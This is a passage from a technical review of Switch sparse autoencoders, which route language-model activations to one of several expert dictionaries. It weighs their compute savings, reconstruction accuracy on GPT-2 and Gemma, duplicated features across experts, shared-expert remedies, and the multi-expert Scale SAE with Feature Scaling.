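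The nearest evidence is thin and conflicting. Another commenter on the forum post wrote a version that loops over the experts and runs each one only on the activations routed to it. The commenter found this much more efficient than ordinary matrix multiplication for large batches and dictionaries, but gave no numbers. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) reused a language model's own router to choose among small dictionaries, and its implementation did not train faster.

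### Why fewer operations may not mean less time

A program that actually skips the unused experts must do extra work, called dispatch. It runs the router on the whole batch, sorts the activations by expert, and copies each group into a contiguous block of memory. Then it runs one matrix multiplication per expert and puts the results back in their original order. FLOP counts don't include any of this copying.

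The multiplications are also small. With 128 experts and a batch of 8,192, each one involves only 64 activations and 192 latents. GPUs are most efficient on large matrices, where each number fetched from memory is used in many operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but move only about 3.35 trillion bytes, so it has to do roughly 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

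These two figures give a rough estimate of how much the small matrices matter. The dense encoder needs 309 billion operations for the batch, which take at least 310 microseconds. Moving its data takes only about 135 microseconds, so arithmetic limits its speed. The 128 experts need only 2.4 billion operations in total, which take 2.4 microseconds. But the GPU still has to fetch all 24,576 encoder vectors, because the batch as a whole uses every expert. Moving those vectors, the activations and the scores takes about 16 microseconds. The routed encoder is therefore at best about 20 times faster, although it does 1/128 of the arithmetic.

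With 16 experts, the same estimate gives 23 microseconds. Going from 16 experts to 128 cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but saves only 7 microseconds, before counting any dispatch overhead.

That overhead could easily be larger. Starting a routine on a GPU takes a few microseconds, so a simple loop over 128 experts could take longer just to start its multiplications than the dense SAE takes to do its single large one. Libraries for mixture-of-experts language models, such as MegaBlocks, avoid this by handling all the groups in one routine. The forum commenter's loop probably did well because large batches and dictionaries made each multiplication big enough that the startup time mattered little.

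Routing doesn't reduce the time spent updating the weights. For each weight, Adam reads four numbers and writes three, or 28 bytes in 32-bit precision. For a dictionary of 24,576 latents, this comes to about a gigabyte per step, which takes the H100 about 320 microseconds, as long as the dense encoder pass. Counting only the encoder pass and the weight update, a step with 128 experts would therefore be less than twice as fast as a dense one.

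Larger batches help a good deal, because the program updates the weights only once per batch. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 activations per batch for most of their experiments, and found that the error at convergence did not depend much on batch size if they tuned the other settings properly. At that size each of the 128 experts would get about 1,024 activations, and the same two costs would fall by a factor of about 13. (These are all best-case figures that ignore caches and everything else in the step, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting hours.)

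Routing doesn't reduce the computation the language model needs to produce the activations. Each layer of GPT-2 small has about 7 million weights, so getting a token to layer 8 takes roughly 60 million multiplications. A dense SAE with sparse kernels then needs about 19 million for its training step, and a Switch SAE with 16 experts needs 1.4 million. If the language model generates each activation afresh, routing lowers the total arithmetic by less than a quarter. Researchers can store activations and reuse them for several SAEs, but 820 million of them take up about 1.3 terabytes, and reading them back takes time. The language model's share of the arithmetic shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. At the same d, a dense encoder needs more multiplications than the language model once it has about 80,000 latents, and with millions of latents the language model's share is tiny.

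### Experts on separate GPUs

Routing may have a better chance of saving training time when the dictionary is too large for one GPU. A dense SAE spread over many GPUs must exchange data between them to find the overall top k, and Gao and colleagues kept this exchange small by capping the number of candidates from each GPU. An autoencoder also has very few layers, so there is little other computation to do while data travels between GPUs. Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales.

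With expert parallelism, each GPU holds whole experts. The router sends each activation to the GPU that holds the chosen expert. That GPU selects the top k locally and sends back a reconstruction. This avoids computing a top k across GPUs but requires sending activations and reconstructions between them. For a batch of 8,192 activations from GPT-2 small, that is at most 12.6 megabytes in each direction at two bytes per number.

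Each step also has to wait for the busiest GPU. Even a perfectly balanced router would produce uneven groups by chance. With an average of 64 activations per expert, the busiest of 128 experts would typically get about 85. Putting 16 experts on each of 8 GPUs reduces the imbalance, so that the busiest GPU typically gets only about 4% more than the average. Very wide dictionaries need bigger batches for the same reason, since 4,000 experts sharing 8,192 activations would get an average of about two each.

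### Running a trained dictionary

It is harder to benefit from routing during training, when a large batch uses all the experts, than when a finished SAE runs alongside a language model as it generates text. Mudide and colleagues expect that monitoring future models will require running SAEs this way, and that AI companies may refuse to do so if it slows the models down much.

A model generating a single text produces one activation per layer at a time. With 16 million latents and d = 768, a dense encoder reads 24.6 gigabytes of encoder vectors for each activation, which takes an H100 about 7 milliseconds. A Switch SAE with 4,000 experts reads only the router and one expert, about 12 megabytes, in about 4 microseconds. The advantage shrinks when the model serves many users at once, because their activations go to different experts, while a dense encoder reads its vectors once for all of them.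 For 100 activations that all go to different experts, the routed encoder would still read about 40 times less data.

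## What routing costs in reconstruction accuracy

A Switch SAE can use only the latents of the expert that the router picked, so it should reconstruct activations somewhat worse than a dense SAE with the same total number of latents. Mudide and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2 small by comparing Switch SAEs with three dense designs, the TopK SAE, the older ReLU SAE, and the Gated SAE, which determines separately which latents are active and how strongly.

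The main runs used layer 8 of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Mudide's group expected this layer to hold rich features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They trained SAEs at sparsity levels from L0 = 8 to 128 and compared the designs at the same L0.

### Equal arithmetic and equal width

In the FLOP-matched runs, the Switch SAEs had 2, 4 or 8 experts of 24,576 latents each. They had lower error and higher loss recovered than all three dense designs, and adding experts improved the results further.

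So a researcher with a fixed compute budget and enough memory gets better reconstructions from a Switch SAE, at least on this layer, though the Switch SAE has two to eight times as many latents.

The width-matched runs are a better test of how routing affects reconstruction accuracy, because the Switch SAE gets no extra latents. In these runs, the TopK SAE had lower error and higher loss recovered than the Switch SAEs with 16, 32, 64 and 128 experts. How the Switch SAE compared with the other two dense designs, Gated and ReLU, depended on the number of experts. With 16 experts, it beat the Gated SAE on both measures, and with 32, only on loss recovered. With 64, it still beat the ReLU SAE on both measures. With 128, it beat the ReLU SAE on loss recovered, and on error at most sparsity levels.

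Mudide and colleagues report savings of up to 128 times when matching the performance of a ReLU SAE, which is a weak baseline. Their experts use TopK, which beats ReLU even without routing, so the comparison mixes a gain from TopK with a loss from routing.

The Switch SAEs did best at low L0. Mudide's group suggest that the frequent features that most improve a given activation's reconstruction may belong to the same cluster, so that one expert can hold them all. Expert size probably matters too, because a small expert has few latents available when k is high.

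### Whether the gap closes in larger dictionaries

In another set of runs, Mudide and colleagues fixed k at 32 and varied dictionary size for TopK SAEs and for Switch SAEs with 8 and 64 experts. Their claim that Switch SAEs need a tenth of the compute comes from these runs. At the same number of latents, TopK again had lower error, and more experts widened the gap. But the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew, and they suggest it may be imperceptible in large-scale training, where people would most want to use routing.

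The sizes they tested are small compared with the dictionaries they have in mind. The curves run from roughly 10 million to 100 million parameters, which is about 6,500 to 65,000 latents at 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights per latent. A dictionary of 16 million latents would be about 250 times as wide as the largest of these.

The number of experts also stayed fixed along each curve. With 64 experts, each expert grows from about 100 latents to about 1,000 over this range. At k = 32, TopK therefore keeps nearly a third of an expert's latents at the small end and 3% at the large end. Some of the narrowing may come from experts becoming large enough to work properly, and that improvement would eventually stop.

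A dictionary of 16 million latents needs the least scoring when it is split into 4,000 experts, so anyone who wanted the full saving would use 4,000 rather than 64. Mudide's group found that adding experts makes a dictionary of a given size less accurate, but they tested nothing close to 4,000.

The gap in error could also shrink because, with k fixed, each doubling of the dictionary may eventually reduce the error less than the one before. Suppose a Switch SAE always needed 1.5 times as many latents as a TopK SAE to reach the same error. At equal dictionary sizes, its error would be noticeably higher where the curve of error against dictionary size is steep and barely higher where it is flat, although routing would waste the same share of latents in both places. The number of extra latents needed to reach the same error is therefore a better measure. Mudide and colleagues describe that gap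 as narrowing too, but they don't quantify it. The trend is encouraging over a tenfold range of sizes, but the claim about large-scale training is an extrapolation.

### Attention and MLP outputs

Each layer of GPT-2 adds to the residual stream through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Mudide and colleagues also trained width-matched SAEs on the outputs of both, and on the residual stream of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. All runs used k = 64, and the Switch SAEs had 8 experts. The dictionaries had 24,576 latents for GPT-2 and 65,536 for Gemma.

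| Model and site | Layer | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream | 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| | 4 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| | 8 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| | 10 | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| GPT-2 attention output | 2 | 0.919 | 0.884 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
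| | 4 | 0.849 | 0.805 | 0.925 | 0.883 |
| | 8 | 0.846 | 0.803 | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| | 10 | 0.892 | 0.863 | 0.942 | 0.883 |
| GPT-2 MLP output | 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.701 |
| | 4 | 0.877 | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.777 |
| | 8 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| | 10 | 0.855 | 0.828 | 0.859 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 2 2B residual stream | 12 | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

(Mudide's group list GPT-2's last tested layer as 10 in their table but call it 12 in the text.)

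In proportion to the existing error, routing increases the error nearly as much on the residual stream as on the MLP output. The loss looks tiny on the residual stream and large elsewhere partly because the residual stream has less error to begin with. At layer 8 of the residual stream, the unexplained variance rises from 0.011 to 0.013, an increase of 18%, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 9% to 29%. The increase at the same layer is 28% for attention and 22% for the MLP. On Gemma's residual stream it is 15%.

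High scores on the residual stream can also hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies activations in which a few extremely large values put most of the variance into a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which raises the overall score. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

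If w were 0.95 at layer 8 of GPT-2, the scores of 0.989 and 0.987 would mean that the TopK SAE explained 78% of the remaining variance and the Switch SAE 74%. The correction multiplies both errors by the same factor, so the Switch SAE's error would still be 18% higher. The layer 2 MLP output may be an example of this problem. Both SAEs explain at least 99.8% of its variance, yet loss recovered is only 0.888 with TopK and 0.701 with routing.

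Loss recovered isn't comparable between sites either. On the residual stream, a score of 0 corresponds to zeroing the whole stream, which erases everything the earlier layers computed. On an attention output, it presumably corresponds to zeroing only that output, which does far less damage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that zeroing the residual stream raised the model's prediction loss by 8 and zeroing the attention output raised it by 0.1. The drop in score from 0.994 to 0.993 would then mean a loss increase of 0.008, and the much larger drop from 0.938 to 0.848 would mean an increase of 0.009.

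Comparing the two SAEs at the same site avoids this problem, and routing still does worse on attention and MLP outputs than on the residual stream. On the residual stream, routing increases the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover by at most a third. On attention outputs, that share grows by at least half, and at layer 8 it rises from 6.2% to 15.2%, about 2.5 times as much. Unexplained variance at that layer rises by only 28%, so the Switch SAE seems to lose information that matters more to the language model than its variance would suggest. On MLP outputs, the unrecovered share grows by a third at layer 10 and by a factor of 2.7 at layer 2.

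Mudide and colleagues don't explain the difference between sites, but one conjecture is that attention outputs are hard to sort into groups. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, and each can add unrelated information from a different earlier token. If almost any combination can occur, any division into experts will separate latents that are required together to reconstruct some activations.

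The balancing loss could also be too strong at these sites. Mudide's group chose α = 3 from tests on GPT-2 small's activations with k = 64, then used it everywhere. The squared error in those tests was roughly 1,050 to 1,250. Attention and MLP outputs are usually much smaller vectors than the residual stream, so their squared errors are smaller, but the balancing term stays the same size. Training might then push the router mainly to spread the load and do little to improve reconstruction. Tuning α separately for each site would be an easy way to test this.

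The runs in the table use eight experts, which reduce the arithmetic of a forward pass by slightly less than a factor of eight. A larger saving would require more experts and probably reduce accuracy further. The table has no FLOP-matched runs, so it's unclear whether extra latents would make up for the loss on attention and MLP outputs. Mudide and colleagues call the lower performance at a fixed number of parameters, especially at these sites, the most significant limitation of their design.

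### A conflicting result with small experts

Xu and colleagues found that their Switch SAE did not beat a TopK SAE at equal compute. They used the same layer of GPT-2 small, text collection and number of training steps as Mudide's group. They also tested both SAEs on biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The Switch SAE did worse there, particularly with 32 or more active latents, and it also recovered less of the language model's loss. Xu and colleagues attribute this to duplicated latents.

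However, the SAEs differed greatly in size. The first two columns of results below come from Mudide's group and the last from Xu's.

| | FLOP-matched, large experts | Width-matched, 32 experts | FLOP-matched, small experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in the TopK SAE | 24,576 | 24,576 | 768 |
| Latents per expert | 24,576 | 768 | 768 |
| Total latents in the Switch SAE | 49,152 to 196,608 | 24,576 | 24,576 |
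| Lower error | Switch | TopK | Not Switch |

The dense SAE in Xu's comparison had no more latents than GPT-2 small's activations have dimensions, so it can't separate more features than dimensions, which is the usual purpose of an SAE. At k = 128, it also uses a sixth of its latents for every activation. The comparison therefore tests whether routing helps when each expert is too small to be a useful SAE by itself. Mudide's FLOP-matched runs test the effect of adding more experts to one that is already a useful size. Routing could easily fail in the first setting and succeed in the second.

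Duplication can explain only part of Xu's result. If all 32 experts in a Switch SAE were exact copies of the dense dictionary, the reconstruction would be the same as the dense SAE's whichever expert the router picked, apart from the effect of multiplying by the router's probability. Complete duplication would therefore produce roughly a tie, but the Switch SAE did worse on the biomedical questions. That needs another cause, perhaps errors from the probability factor, or experts that each trained on only about a thirty-second of the data. A router trained on web pages might also send unfamiliar text to an unsuitable expert, which can't happen in a dense SAE.

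Xu's comparison and Mudide's width-matched runs both include a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 latents each. Mudide's version reconstructed activations better than a ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents, but Xu's did not beat a TopK SAE with 768. If both groups trained the Switch SAE equally well, a TopK SAE should be able to beat a ReLU SAE 32 times its width. This is possible, since TopK is the better design, but it would be surprising.

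In the tests of α by Mudide and colleagues, Switch SAEs had a squared error of roughly 1,050 to 1,250 at k = 64, summed over the 768 numbers in an activation. Xu and colleagues average over those numbers instead, so an equally good Switch SAE should score about 1.4 to 1.6 on their scale. A much higher error for their Switch SAE would point to a problem in its training.

Xu's training loss leaves out the factor d that Mudide's includes in the balancing term, which makes balancing 768 times weaker for the same α. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because an α of 3 without that factor is equivalent to about 0.004 in Mudide's formula. Mudide's group tested a range that includes this value, and error varied by only about 20% across it.

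Neither group varied the size of the experts while keeping their number fixed and matching the dense SAE to one expert each time. Running 32 experts at sizes from 768 to 24,576 latents each, with the same code for both designs, would show how large an expert has to be before the extra latents help.

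## Why experts learn the same features, and how many are duplicated

At equal width, a Switch SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than a dense SAE. One reason is that several experts often learn a latent for the same feature, so the dictionary represents fewer distinct features than it has latents. Mudide and colleagues say this duplication occurs because only one expert reconstructs each activation.

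### Why a router cannot separate the features

Suppose an activation contains two features, "this text is in Spanish" and "this text is about medicine". The chosen expert needs a latent for each, because no other expert can add anything to the reconstruction. If the router sorts activations by language, one expert gets all the Spanish text, but every expert gets some medical text. Sorting by subject instead spreads the Spanish text across the experts. Each expert must then either learn its own latent for the feature the router doesn't sort by or reconstruct those activations without it.

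Even a perfect router could not avoid this duplication. Call a feature confined if every activation that contains it goes to the same expert. Each activation goes to only one expert, so two confined features that ever occur in the same activation must share an expert. If every feature is confined, any features linked by a chain of co-occurrences must therefore share an expert too. In language, common features such as "this token starts a new word" link almost all the others. Confining every feature would then mean sending nearly every activation to one expert, which the load-balancing loss is meant to prevent.

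Xu and colleagues ran 1,500 past-tense verbs through an SAE with one active expert per token and counted how many each expert processed. The verbs were spread fairly evenly over the experts, so nearly every expert would need its own past-tense latent for the SAE to represent the past tense wherever it occurs.

Some features appear in activations routed to several experts but are not learned by all of them. Each expert has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to use them for the features that most reduce that expert's error. A feature that is strong and common among an expert's activations will probably get a latent, but one that appears only occasionally may not, and it will then be missing from that expert's reconstructions. A count of duplicates doesn't include these missing features.

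Each copy also trains on fewer examples. A feature present in 1% of activations occurs about 8.2 million times in the main training runs. If those occurrences divide evenly among the experts, each copy trains on about 512,000 of them with 16 experts and about 64,000 with 128.

A feature that has nearly the same strength in every activation needs no copies, because the shared offset $b_{pre}$ can represent it. But the offset is constant, so it doesn't help with a feature that is present in only half the activations.

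### How much room duplicates could take up

Suppose s latents need a copy in every expert. Together the copies take up Ns of the M places in the dictionary, where s would have been enough, so the number of distinct latents is

$$M - (N-1)\,s$$

The table shows the result for M = 24,576 and s = 100. (The 100 is made up, to show how the loss depends on the number of experts.)

| Experts | Latents per expert | Distinct latents | Share of the dictionary lost |
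|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 23,076 | 6% |
| 32 | 768 | 21,476 | 13% |
| 64 | 384 | 18,276 | 26% |
| 128 | 192 | 11,876 | 52% |

The share of latents lost to duplication is roughly s, the number the experts have in common, divided by the size of one expert, so duplication does the most damage when experts are small. It matters little in the FLOP-matched runs. With 8 experts of 24,576 latents each, 100 latents common to all experts would waste 700 of the 196,608 places, or 0.4%. Even if all the experts had half their latents in common, the Switch SAE would still have 4.5 times as many distinct latents as the dense one.

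This could partly explain why the accuracy gap narrows in larger dictionaries. With 64 experts and s = 50, duplicates waste 48% of a dictionary of 6,500 latents but only 5% of one with 65,000. However, s may not stay fixed. Wider SAEs tend to split a general feature into several more specific ones, and each of those may need copies too. If s grew in proportion to M, the share lost would not fall.

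### How many duplicates there are

Mudide and colleagues looked for duplicates by finding each decoder vector's nearest neighbour in the dictionary. They measured similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then counted the latents whose nearest neighbour had a similarity above 0.9, an angle of less than 26 degrees. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same comparison as a general way to find redundant latents.

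The TopK SAE had no latents with a neighbour that close. In the Switch SAEs, 5 to 10% of latents did, or about 1,200 to 2,500 in a dictionary of 24,576.

With 16 experts, the made-up figure of 100 shared latents fits this range, since 1,600 copies are 6.5% of the dictionary. With 128 experts, the copies would make up 52% of the dictionary, far above the range. If the measured share were 5 to 10% with 128 experts, only about 10 to 19 latents would have a close copy in every expert. If more features than that are common to all the text, some experts must lack them or have versions too different to pass the cut-off.

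The count doesn't show whether the two members of a pair belong to different experts, but Mudide's group also compared whole experts. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts, the decoder vectors of different experts were more similar than those of random blocks of a TopK SAE, which had a similarity of about 0.2. A t-SNE plot of the decoder vectors (a flat map designed to keep near neighbours together) contained tight groups of latents from different experts, which is how copies of a common feature should look.

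Dense SAEs can contain near-copies. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found few in SAEs trained on language models, although some had 10 to 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, near-copies made up a meaningful fraction of the dictionary. Anyone who builds a routed SAE for images should therefore also count near-copies in a dense SAE before attributing duplication to the router.

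Xu and colleagues used the same cut-off of 0.9 and also found high redundancy with one active expert, which they say their own design cuts by 99%. They also compared pairs of verbs. With one of 64 experts active, most pairs had no active latents in common, and they conclude that similar tokens activate different copies of the same latents. That may be true, but the test is weak because two tokens that go to different experts can't have a latent in common, whatever the latents represent. If all 64 experts were used equally, a random pair of tokens would go to the same one only 1.6% of the time.

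### What the count misses

The count includes every member of a duplicated group, even the one worth keeping, so it overstates the lost capacity. When 10% of features are counted as duplicates, 5% of the dictionary is wasted if they all come in pairs, and 9.4% if they come in groups of 16.

Losing even 10% of the latents would probably not explain the whole drop in accuracy. At layer 8, eight experts left 18% more variance unexplained than a TopK SAE of the same width. If losing a tenth of the latents caused all of that increase, doubling a dictionary should cut the unexplained variance to about a third of its original value, a much larger improvement than is usual for SAEs. Likely causes of the rest include features missing from some experts and near-copies below the cut-off.

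There could be many such near-copies, because 0.9 is a strict cut-off. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) added latents from a 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE one at a time to a 768-latent SAE. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, while more similar ones tended to increase it. By that standard, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 is already largely redundant. The comparison with routing isn't exact, because copies in different experts are never active together. In the experiment, an added latent could be active together with the one it resembled, so the SAE could add the same thing to its reconstruction twice.

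Experts may also learn the same feature in different ways because they start from different random weights and train on different activations. Even SAEs trained on the same data can find substantially different features if their random seeds differ, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For example, one expert might have a single latent where another has three more specific ones, all pointing more than 26 degrees away from it.

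Mudide and colleagues also measured the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, which needs no cut-off and so reflects near-copies too. But very different dictionaries can have the same average. For example, the average rises by 0.06 if 10% of latents go from a similarity of 0.4 to 1.0, or if every latent's similarity rises by 0.06.

A more basic problem is that a decoder vector shows what a latent writes but not when it is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that latents from two SAEs can have identical decoder vectors and never be active on the same input, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. They also analyze the case where one SAE has a single latent and the other has several in its place, all writing the same direction but each active on its own part of the inputs. A latent duplicated exactly in every expert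 of a Switch SAE fits this description.

Their measure of activation similarity is 1 for two latents that are always active together in fixed proportion and 0 for two that are never active together. The similarity between the undivided latent and one of its pieces is the square root of the piece's share of the total squared activation, which is 0.25 for 16 equal pieces and 0.09 for 128. A researcher who searched a Switch SAE for a dense SAE's latent by comparing activations would therefore find only poor matches, even though the pieces together cover the feature completely.

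In practice the copies' encoder vectors probably differ too. An expert that receives mostly computer code has to distinguish a closing bracket from the other punctuation in code, while an expert that receives news articles has to make different distinctions. Their latents could write the same direction but respond to somewhat different inputs, and treating them as one latent would then lose information.

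Duplicates can also occur within a single expert. In an SAE with several active experts, Xu and colleagues found two latents in the same expert that both seemed to represent the company Apple or its iOS software. Both were also active on the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit. They judged the meanings from the five tokens that activated each latent most strongly, so a longer list may reveal differences. Such a pair is more wasteful than a pair in different experts because it can use up two of the k active latents.

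### An expert that is always active

One remedy is to store the common latents once, in an extra expert that processes every activation. In comments on the forum post by Mudide and colleagues, one interpretability researcher warned that every expert might have to learn the very common features, and another suggested keeping one expert always on. Mudide agreed that routing to a single expert would force redundancy and planned to try the suggestion. The later paper leaves the removal of duplicates to future work.

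With a shared expert $E_0$, the reconstruction would be

$$\hat{x} = E_0(x - b_{pre}) + p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{pre}$$

The shared expert doesn't need to be weighted by a router probability because it is always active. Its latents would also remain available when a small rewording changes which other expert is selected, so the rewording would no longer have to replace the whole code. The designer would still have to decide how many of the k active latents should come from the shared expert and how many from the routed one, or let the two compete for them.

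Whether this is worth the extra arithmetic depends on the number of experts. In the earlier example with 128 experts, moving the 100 common latents into a shared expert while keeping the total at 24,576 roughly doubles the number of distinct latents, from 11,876 to 24,576. The router and the encoders then compute 31% more dot products per activation, 419 instead of 320. With 16 experts, the same change gives about 6% more distinct latents for 6% more dot products, which is no better than making the experts slightly larger.

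Designers of language models had the same idea, which the survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) credits to DeepSeekMoE, a design in which some experts process every token. As with SAEs, tokens sent to different experts may need the same knowledge, and each expert then has to store it. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats the function to be learned as a common part plus a separate remainder for each region of the inputs. With a shared expert, each routed expert has to learn only its own remainder. Otherwise it has to learn both parts, which it can do if it is flexible enough. That fits the count above, in which duplication does little harm when experts are large.

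Shared experts have had mixed results in other kinds of model. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open language model, compared 4 active experts out of 32 with one shared expert plus 3 out of 31. It decided against sharing, noting that the change removes almost 90% of the possible combinations of experts (from 35,960 to 4,495). This objection doesn't apply to a Switch SAE, where the router picks one expert and would still have N to choose from. *Mixture of experts architectures for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) found that shared experts made models of the forces between atoms more accurate at almost every number of active experts tested. Making about half of the active experts shared worked well.

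In an older precedent from dictionary learning, Vu and Monga (2016) learned one dictionary for patterns common to all classes of images and a separate one for each class, in *Learning a low-rank shared dictionary for object classification*. *Fast Low-rank Shared Dictionary Learning for Image Classification* (2016) explains that without a constraint, the shared dictionary may absorb the patterns that distinguish the classes, so they make it span only a few dimensions. A small shared expert already has this limit, since 100 decoder vectors span at most 100 dimensions. A large one could well take over features that belong in the routed experts, because it trains on all activations while each routed expert trains on only a fraction of them.

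As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of adding an always-active expert to a Switch SAE, or of merging a Switch SAE's duplicate features after training. Bistras and Johnson have not measured duplication in their routed dictionaries, but they list counting the duplicates as a next step.

Methods for removing duplicates from dense SAEs may not work for duplicates between experts. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty on pairs of latents, weighted more heavily the closer their decoder vectors are. When a dense SAE loses one of two copies, it can still use the other for every activation. A similar penalty between experts could do harm, because an expert that loses its copy can't use the one in another expert.

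Merging after training has the same difficulty, so the merged latent would have to go into a shared expert. Merging would free space in the dictionary but not reduce arithmetic. If all 16 experts have a copy, the SAE scores one shared latent instead of one routed latent. If only two have a copy, it scores an extra latent for every activation that goes to the other 14. Only large groups are therefore worth merging.

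*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* comes closest to testing a merge of duplicate latents, in another experiment that moved latents from one trained dense SAE into another and removed the similar ones already there. In a Switch SAE, one encoder vector would also have to replace up to 16 that had adapted to different inputs, so the merged dictionary would probably need some further training. A more cautious option is to merge only the decoder vectors and keep each expert's encoder vector, which would save almost half of the weights in a large group of copies.

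## Activating several experts for each activation

If experts duplicate features because each activation goes to only one of them, one remedy is to send each activation to several. Mudide and colleagues suggested this in their first write-up and warned that the amount of computation would grow with the number of experts chosen. Xu and colleagues built such a design, called Scale SAE, in November 2025. They also added Feature Scaling, a change to the encoder that they say makes the latents more diverse.

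### How Scale SAE combines its experts

The router computes a probability $p_i(x)$ for each of the N experts, as in a Switch SAE, but selects the e experts with the highest probabilities. Call this set T. Each selected expert scores all its latents:

$$f_i = W_i^{enc}x$$

A single TopK then looks at the scores from all e experts together, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. If $z_i$ holds what is left of expert i's scores, the reconstruction is

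$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,W_i^{dec}z_i$$

(Xu and colleagues leave the offset $b_{pre}$ out of these formulas.) The loss is again the squared error plus the load-balancing term.

TopK is applied globally across the selected experts, so each expert can contribute a different number of latents. With k = 32 and e = 8, an equal quota would take four latents from every expert, even if only one of them was useful. Xu and colleagues give the example of the token "apples" in a sentence about fruit. Of the eight strongest latents, four came from expert 0 (plural nouns, plants, countable nouns and fruits), two from expert 50 (both for Apple or iOS), and one each from experts 53 and 61.

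Under these formulas, TopK compares the raw scores before the router's weights apply, so it can discard a score that would have contributed more to the reconstruction than one it keeps. Suppose k = 2, the first expert has weight 0.6 and scores of 6 and 4, and the second has weight 0.3 and scores of 5 and 1. TopK keeps the 6 and the 5, which contribute 3.6 and 1.5, and discards the 4, which would have contributed 2.4. Training can adjust the encoders to make such mistakes less common, but it probably can't eliminate them, because the router's weights change from one activation to the next.

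### Why several experts should reduce duplication

When several experts are active at once, features that occur together don't have to share an expert. For example, a Switch SAE needs one expert with latents for both Spanish and medicine to reconstruct an activation from a Spanish medical text. With two experts per activation (e = 2), the router can choose one for Spanish and another for medicine, and neither needs a copy of the other's latents.

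Activating several experts also gives the router many more sets of latents to choose from. A Switch SAE with 32 experts has 32 possible sets, while choosing 2 of 64 experts gives 2,016 and choosing 8 of 256 gives about 410 trillion. And the code changes less when a small change in the input crosses a routing boundary. If one of eight selected experts is replaced, the latents of the other seven remain available, whereas a Switch SAE replaces its whole code.

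But activating several experts doesn't help with very common features. In each of Xu's main settings, an activation uses 1/32 of the experts, so with even loads each expert processes 1/32 of the activations. A feature present in half of all activations then needs a latent in at least 16 experts, or the dictionary will sometimes miss it. The same limit applies to a Switch SAE with 32 experts. An expert that is always active would avoid this limit, but Scale SAE doesn't have one.

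### Feature Scaling

Feature Scaling splits each expert's encoder matrix into the average of its rows and each row's deviation from that average. If the expert has n latents and $w_{ij}$ is the encoder vector of latent j, then

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}$$

$$\hat{w}_{ij} = \bar{w}_i + (1+\omega)(w_{ij} - \bar{w}_i)$$

The expert scores activations with $\hat{w}_{ij}$, and ω is trained along with the other parameters. Xu and colleagues took the idea from high-pass filters in computer vision, which keep the fine detail in an image and weaken the smooth background. They call the average the low-frequency component and the deviations from it the high-frequency component. The analogy is loose because the latents in an expert have no order, so nothing varies slowly or quickly along them.

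Each score's distance from its expert's average is multiplied by 1 + ω. For example, one expert might have scores of 10, 9 and 8 (average 9), and another 9.5, 1 and 0 (average 3.5). With ω = 0.5, the first expert's top score rises from 10 to 10.5, and the second's from 9.5 to 12.5. For fixed weights, a positive ω never changes the order within an expert, but it can change which experts' latents the global TopK keeps, favouring latents that score well above their own expert's average.

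Still, Feature Scaling doesn't let the encoder do anything new. For any positive ω, an ordinary encoder could learn the vectors $\hat{w}_{ij}$ directly and give exactly the same scores. Any benefit must come from how training gets there. Let $G_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat{w}_{ij}$, and $\bar{G}$ the average of these gradients over the expert's latents. Differentiating the formula gives the gradient for the underlying weights:

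$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \bar{G} + (1+\omega)(G_j - \bar{G})$$

Under plain gradient descent, the deviations in the final encoder move $(1+\omega)^2$ times as far per step as they would without scaling, because $1+\omega$ multiplies both the gradient and the resulting weight update. With Adam, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, they move about $1+\omega$ times as far. Feature Scaling therefore acts much like a higher learning rate for the encoder. Training can also enlarge all the deviations at once by changing $\omega$.

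This second effect could matter a lot in Scale SAE. The weights of the selected experts sum to at most 1, so with eight experts they average at most 1/8, and the latents must be much larger to compensate. If the encoder vectors in an expert point in very different directions, their average is short. For 96 vectors of equal length at right angles, the average accounts for only about 1% of their total squared length. Feature Scaling would then come close to multiplying the whole encoder by 1 + ω, which would help compensate for the small weights.

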